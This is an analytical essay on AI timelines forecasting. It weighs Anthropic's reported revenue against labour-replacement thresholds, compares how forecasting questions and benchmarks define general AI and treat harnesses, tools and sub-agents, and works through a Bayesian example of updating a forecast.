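Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned share sale, covers the whole market for one company's models. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. The $16.3 billion is probably unaudited, as half-year figures usually are.

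Many businesses evidently find a fixed-weight model worth paying for. Anthropic's customers mostly pay according to how much they use, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that over 11,900 of them generated at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. This doesn't show that customers were getting the service almost free, because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge that arose when the company became more valuable. The operating loss was only $693 million.

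But revenue can grow much faster than the work it pays for. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose roughly twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If other customers are similar, a 14-fold rise in Anthropic's revenue could reflect a far smaller rise in useful output.

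Even so, Patel's argument from low revenue has weakened somewhat. At the first-half rate, Anthropic alone would take in about $33 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of $30 trillion, a midrange reading of his estimate of what knowledge workers earn. That gap is still enormous, but it is a tenth of the one he described in December 2025, and it narrowed without continual learning.

### What companies earn

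Spending on AI should eventually show up in customers' accounts. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues' *The state of AI in 2026* reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of all respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, essentially unchanged from the previous year's survey, for which IT Brief Australia gives 39%.

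The two figures describe different groups, so they don't show that agents spread without raising profits. The 40% covers only large companies, and the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%. The question about profit also counts respondents instead of dollars, so the 37% would stay the same if every company that already benefited had doubled its gain. And competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit.

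The survey can't separate the four possible causes either, though it contains a hint about one. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. This suggests that the way many companies have arranged work around the model is holding them back, and that poor harnesses are part of the problem. Alternatively, companies that are doing well may have more money and patience for reorganising.

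### How close is a quarter of white-collar work?

In software, the estimates are surprisingly close to the threshold. If each developer releases 1.3 times as much, the same output would take about 23% fewer developers, or 32% fewer at 1.46 times. Both calculations generously assume that releases measure the whole job and that every developer gains as much as those in the studies. One research team considers its own company closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

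Developers are a small part of the white-collar workforce, though, and there is little sign of a similar change elsewhere. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but they didn't say by how much. Only 14% of those at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a reduction in staff over the past year, while about two-thirds reported little or no change. Even if every organisation with a reported reduction had cut a fifth of its staff, that would come to less than 3% of jobs, assuming those organisations were of average size. Staff numbers are an imperfect guide, since a company can use the time it saves to do more.

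Anthropic's revenue gives a second rough estimate. By Sumner's estimate, Bun's $165,000 of tokens replaced three engineer-years of work, which would cost $900,000 at an assumed $300,000 a year per engineer. If every dollar customers spent replaced as much labour, Anthropic's $33 billion of revenue would correspond to about $180 billion worth of labour. The threshold is a quarter of $30 trillion, or $7.5 trillion, so even on this very favourable assumption Anthropic's models would be doing a little over 2% of the work required. Other AI companies would add to that, but together they would need to replace about 40 times as much labour as Anthropic to reach the threshold.

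## How forecasting questions treat systems made of several parts

Many well-known forecasts give a date for the first "general AI system", so judging them requires deciding whether a model with notes, tools and helper programs is one system or several. Estimating how much labour AI has replaced doesn't require knowing what software surrounds the model.

### What "unified" rules out

Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions about when somebody will announce a general AI system. One is about "weakly general" AI, and the other sets harder tasks. Anthony (2020) opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, and its page showed the median forecasts for both questions in October 2025. A year later, the easier question had about 1,800 forecasters and the harder one about 1,900.

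| Question | Median, late October 2025 | Median, late October 2026 | Middle half of the forecast, late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an early version of the easier question, requires a system to complete four tasks. It must converse well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, awarded to programs that pass as human. It must work out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to, and match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

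Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* is a copy of the harder question on a play-money prediction market. The tasks are holding a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify the machine, assembling a model Ferrari, taking a broad test of expert knowledge, and solving a set of programming problems.

Both questions require "a single unified software system" that can, for example, explain its reasoning or report its progress. The system must not be merely "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in tasks of this kind.

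The requirement to explain is easy to meet. A chatbot connected to a chess program could report each move and give a plausible reason for it, even though it had no part in choosing the move. According to the question's text, the requirement isn't really meant to test introspection, so a plausible reason may be enough. The ban on cobbling together specialised programs is stricter. A system that switches between one program for the SAT and another for the video game would clearly fail. A general model that runs Python for the SAT and keeps notes on the game probably passes, because the same model does every task and its extra parts aren't specialised to any of them.

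Two people who debated the easier question online understood the clause differently. The critic pointed out that a company could fine-tune one existing model on all the listed tasks. The result would be unified in the strictest sense, since nobody could find a separate *Montezuma's Revenge* part in its weights, but it might be bad at everything else. The defender thought the purpose of requiring such different tasks from one system was to exclude a system trained only for them. The critic replied that the clause doesn't mention training. The defender accepted this but said nobody seemed to have built such a model, though it looked possible.

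The critic is right about the wording. The early version limits the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, but it allows any amount of other mathematics, and a developer could train the model on games very like *Montezuma's Revenge*. A narrowly trained model therefore clearly counts as unified, while a far more general model with a harness only probably does, even though a question about generality should favor the more general model.

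The critic also argued that a combined forecast is unusable if forecasters interpret the question differently. In an invented example, 510 of 1,000 forecasters read the clause loosely and expect 2028, and the other 490 read it strictly and expect 2036. The median is 2028, but if 20 of the loose readers switch to the strict reading of "unified", it jumps to 2036, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Real forecasts are spread over many years, so the jump would be smaller. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence (the median is 28), and that answer depends on the same word.

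#### The smaller print

Some less prominent wording in the question affects workarounds more than the word "unified" does. The system must learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from "just visual inputs and standard controls", which would exclude a harness like the one that read *Pokémon Blue*'s memory for Gemini. But nothing in the question restricts where the system stores what it learns, so a notes file appears to be allowed.

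The harder question requires "top-1" accuracy on the programming problems, as opposed to generating several outputs and selecting the best. Land's puzzle system generated up to 29 candidates and had judges choose among them. A programming system could do the same only if "output" means the answer it finally submits, rather than each draft. The model Ferrari task is the most permissive, since the system is allowed suitable robotic equipment and written instructions.

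The two questions put surprisingly little weight on whether a system keeps what it learns. The only task in either that explicitly calls for learning is *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is in the easier question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model that can't create new abilities for itself could satisfy the harder one. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. That estimate is weak evidence because it comes from only seven people, but the worry is reasonable.

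Resolving the harder question doesn't require a public demonstration either. A "confident credible statement" from the developers is enough, and so is a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he chooses. Two of those three voters could therefore decide the question based on their own interpretation of "unified."

For both questions, the official date is when somebody first described the system in public, even if the judgement comes later. This may explain why, in late October 2026, a quarter of the forecast probability for weakly general AI was on past dates. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers, but others may think an existing system already qualifies.

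### Definitions based on a job

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

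A commercial product usually includes a harness, so this definition seems to allow tools and notes. It is less clear whether one model sold with separate add-ons for law and accounting would count as a system. The cost limit covers inference, the cost of running the model, but not the hours people spend on notes and pipelines, which could be most of the expense.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date, on the same condition, was 2047. These dates are nearly two decades later than the median for Metaculus's harder question. The difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap, since outdoing strong professionals in every office job is much harder than passing four tests. But the forecasters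 also differ, and the institute did its survey five months earlier.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this as full automation of coding. In August 2026, the group described it as an AI so valuable for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

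These descriptions set different thresholds. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI once it works faster with AI alone than with engineers alone. Full automation requires it to work almost as fast with AI alone as with both. In a hypothetical case where its speed is 100 with both, 30 with engineers alone and 40 with AI alone, the company would keep the AI, but losing its engineers would still slow it by 60%.

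Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, has names for several points on this scale:

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | *A* > 0: AI alone makes some progress |
| Parity | *A* ≥ *H*: losing the AI would hurt at least as much as losing the people |
| Full automation, by the blog's own threshold | *A* > 0.75*B*: losing the people costs less than a quarter of the speed |
| Supremacy | *A* > *B*: the people slow the work down |

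The automated coder of August 2026 is at about parity in coding. According to the blog, someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median timeline by changing the definition. None of its milestones depends on how engineers build the AI. The blog even suggests that agents that start sub-agents and leave notes for each other might already be adequate for AI research, though they would probably get stuck within weeks. In practice, nobody would see AI become adequate, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

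METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR runs the model as an agent, without human help, in a general-purpose harness that lets it execute code and commands, so the time horizon measures the performance of the model and the harness together.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when a model would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. A harness that multiplied this by 2.6 would bring it to eight hours without changing the weights. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public puzzle games, though scores and time horizons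 aren't comparable. A question about time horizons should therefore name the harness. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the author suspects that time horizon is "too poorly defined" to set the threshold for automation, and expects that rough estimates of how much AI speeds people up would be more precise.

The last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027", with no definition, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The report marks its own predictions each year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It also requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. That is a good rule, but it can't be applied to "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

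| Criterion | Tools | Several models | Pipelines people built | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, both questions | Allowed, with limits on some tasks | Probably allowed if they are integrated | A separate one for each task would fail | Not mentioned, though the tests imply none |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Apparently allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Automated coder | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No human coders, but other staff remain |
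| METR's time horizon | Code and commands | Each result is for one named model | A general-purpose harness | None during the task |

### The same assistant under five clauses

These criteria use five kinds of clause, and one criterion can combine several. To see how much these clauses matter, suppose an accounts department uses a model that runs code to check totals, keeps its own notes file, and sends batches of invoices to *sub-agents*, which are copies of the same model that do part of the work and report back. After three months, the system makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did, but it costs three times as much per invoice as a clerk, and a clerk answers its questions about one invoice in fifty.

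| Clause | Requirement | Verdict | What could reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | The parts work as an integrated whole | Passes | Using a different specialised model for each type of invoice |
| No outside tools | The model works without other software | Fails | Treating the code interpreter and notes as part of the model |
| Limited budget | The cost is at most five times a clerk's | Passes | Lowering the limit to twice a clerk's cost |
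| No human help | Nobody assists during the work | Fails | Allowing the questions a new employee would ask |
| Outcome only | The assistant alone does at least as well as the clerks alone | Probably passes | Bad guesses on the invoices it now asks about |

The assistant passes three clauses and fails two, even though nobody disputes what it did. Most of these verdicts are also less certain than they look. A sub-agent has the same weights as the main model, so a grader who bans outside tools might or might not ban it. If people's work on the notes adds two and a half times a clerk's cost per invoice, the total rises to five and a half times the clerk's cost, and the assistant fails the cost clause. It would still pass under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because that work isn't inference.

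A ban on human help holds a system to a stricter standard than human clerks, who ask each other questions. The ban also needs a starting time, because an engineer who writes a 6% surcharge limit into the software on Monday has helped with every haulage invoice it processes on Tuesday.

An outcome clause avoids arguments over what belongs to the system, but people may then argue over what caused the outcome, as in the METR investigation of Anthropic that Zvi describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. She didn't need to decide whether a notes file is part of a model, but METR did have to judge how much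 of the acceleration came from AI, and thought it was probably more than half.

Many people shortened their timelines after that report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi warns that they are often talking about different milestones. He distinguishes AI that fully automates AI research from AI that can do every digital task.

### A clause with fewer gaps

For forecasters who want to know whether AI can learn a job, by whatever means, a clearer criterion might read:

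> One AI system must start a job on the same day as a new employee and, after six months, do it at least as well as the employee does. The system may include several models, tools, stored text and other software. Its builders must finish it before they see the employer's tasks. After that, people may give it only the access, instructions, answers and corrections that they would give the employee, and only the system may change its own notes, code or weights. The cost of running it, including the time people spend helping it, must be no more than twice the employee's pay. Three judges, whom both sides choose in advance, will publish the results for this system and for an identical one that they reset to its starting state every month.

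The assistant in the example would fail because it costs three times as much as a clerk, and everyone could see why. Its questions to the clerk would add to its cost but wouldn't disqualify it. A clerk could mention the 6% limit, but an engineer couldn't write it into the assistant's software.

The monthly reset extends the earlier idea of wiping notes files every month by also resetting any code or weights the system has changed. Publishing both results serves the same purpose as ARC Prize's reporting of results from two harnesses. A forecaster interested in native learning should write a separate question in which judges delete everything except the weights before the final test.

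The judges would still have to decide how much instruction a new employee normally gets, but twenty pages of rules written specially for the AI would be too much. A job with few surprises would be a poor choice, because the system might do it well on the first day.

### What the dispute does to a forecast

A forecaster who isn't sure whether workarounds are enough doesn't have to wait for an answer. Suppose the forecast is for AI to transform white-collar work by a certain date, and "transform" has a fixed definition based on outcomes. All the probabilities that follow are invented. If workarounds suffice, the chance of transformation is 0.6, and if they don't, it is 0.2. With a probability *p* that they suffice, the forecast is

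$$0.6p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.$$

At even odds, *p* is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.40. Suppose the forecaster then sees evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if workarounds suffice as if they don't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio, so they become 7 to 3, which raises *p* to 0.7 and the forecast to 0.48.

| How many times as likely the evidence is if workarounds suffice | New value of *p* | New forecast |
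|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 7/3 | 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

Evidence about workarounds alone cannot take this forecast below 0.2 or above 0.6, its two starting figures. Someone who started with 0.35 and 0.30 could almost ignore the dispute. The starting figures may also change, because a striking success is a sign that AI is improving generally, and later models may do what pipelines do now. If the same evidence raised the 0.6 to 0.65, the forecast would be about 0.52.

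The calculation wouldn't work for a forecast of native learning. Proof that notes were enough wouldn't bring native learning closer, and could delay it if companies lost interest in alternatives to notes.

#### What would deserve a ratio of 7/3

Most impressive results should change a forecast only slightly. People who think workarounds suffice and people who doubt it both expect harnesses to raise benchmark scores, so a new record might be 90% likely if workarounds suffice and 80% likely if they don't. That likelihood ratio of 1.125 raises the probability that workarounds suffice from 0.40 to about 0.43.

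A six-month trial under the draft clause would be much stronger evidence, provided the weights stayed fixed and the job was one like podcast editing, where Patel expects notes to fail. The trial would succeed if the system caught up with the new employee and a copy that was reset every month did not. Even if workarounds suffice in general, a poor harness or unreliable computer use could make the trial fail, so a 70% chance of success seems fair. If they don't suffice, the trial could still succeed because this job left unusually good records. Allowing a 30% chance for that gives a likelihood ratio of 7/3.

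Failure would then be 30% likely in one case and 70% likely in the other, so observing a failure would lower the forecast to 0.32. With even odds at the start, success and failure are equally likely, and the average of 0.48 and 0.32 is 0.40, which matches the original forecast. A forecaster who would raise the number after a success but not lower it after a failure is making a mistake.

How the result reaches the public matters almost as much as the trial itself. Suppose a vendor runs the trial with five customers and announces only the best result. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one success is

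$$1 - 0.3^5 \approx 0.998 \quad \text{if workarounds suffice, and} \quad 1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.832 \quad \text{if they do not.}$$

The ratio falls to 1.2 and the forecast rises only to 0.42. A single trial that the company announced in advance would have moved the forecast four times as far.

Three independent successes, all announced in advance, would multiply the odds by about 12.7 and raise the forecast to 0.57. Trials in three offices of the same accountancy firm, using the same model and harness, would be far from independent. Successes in accounting, video editing and laboratory work, with harnesses from different builders, would be closer to independent.
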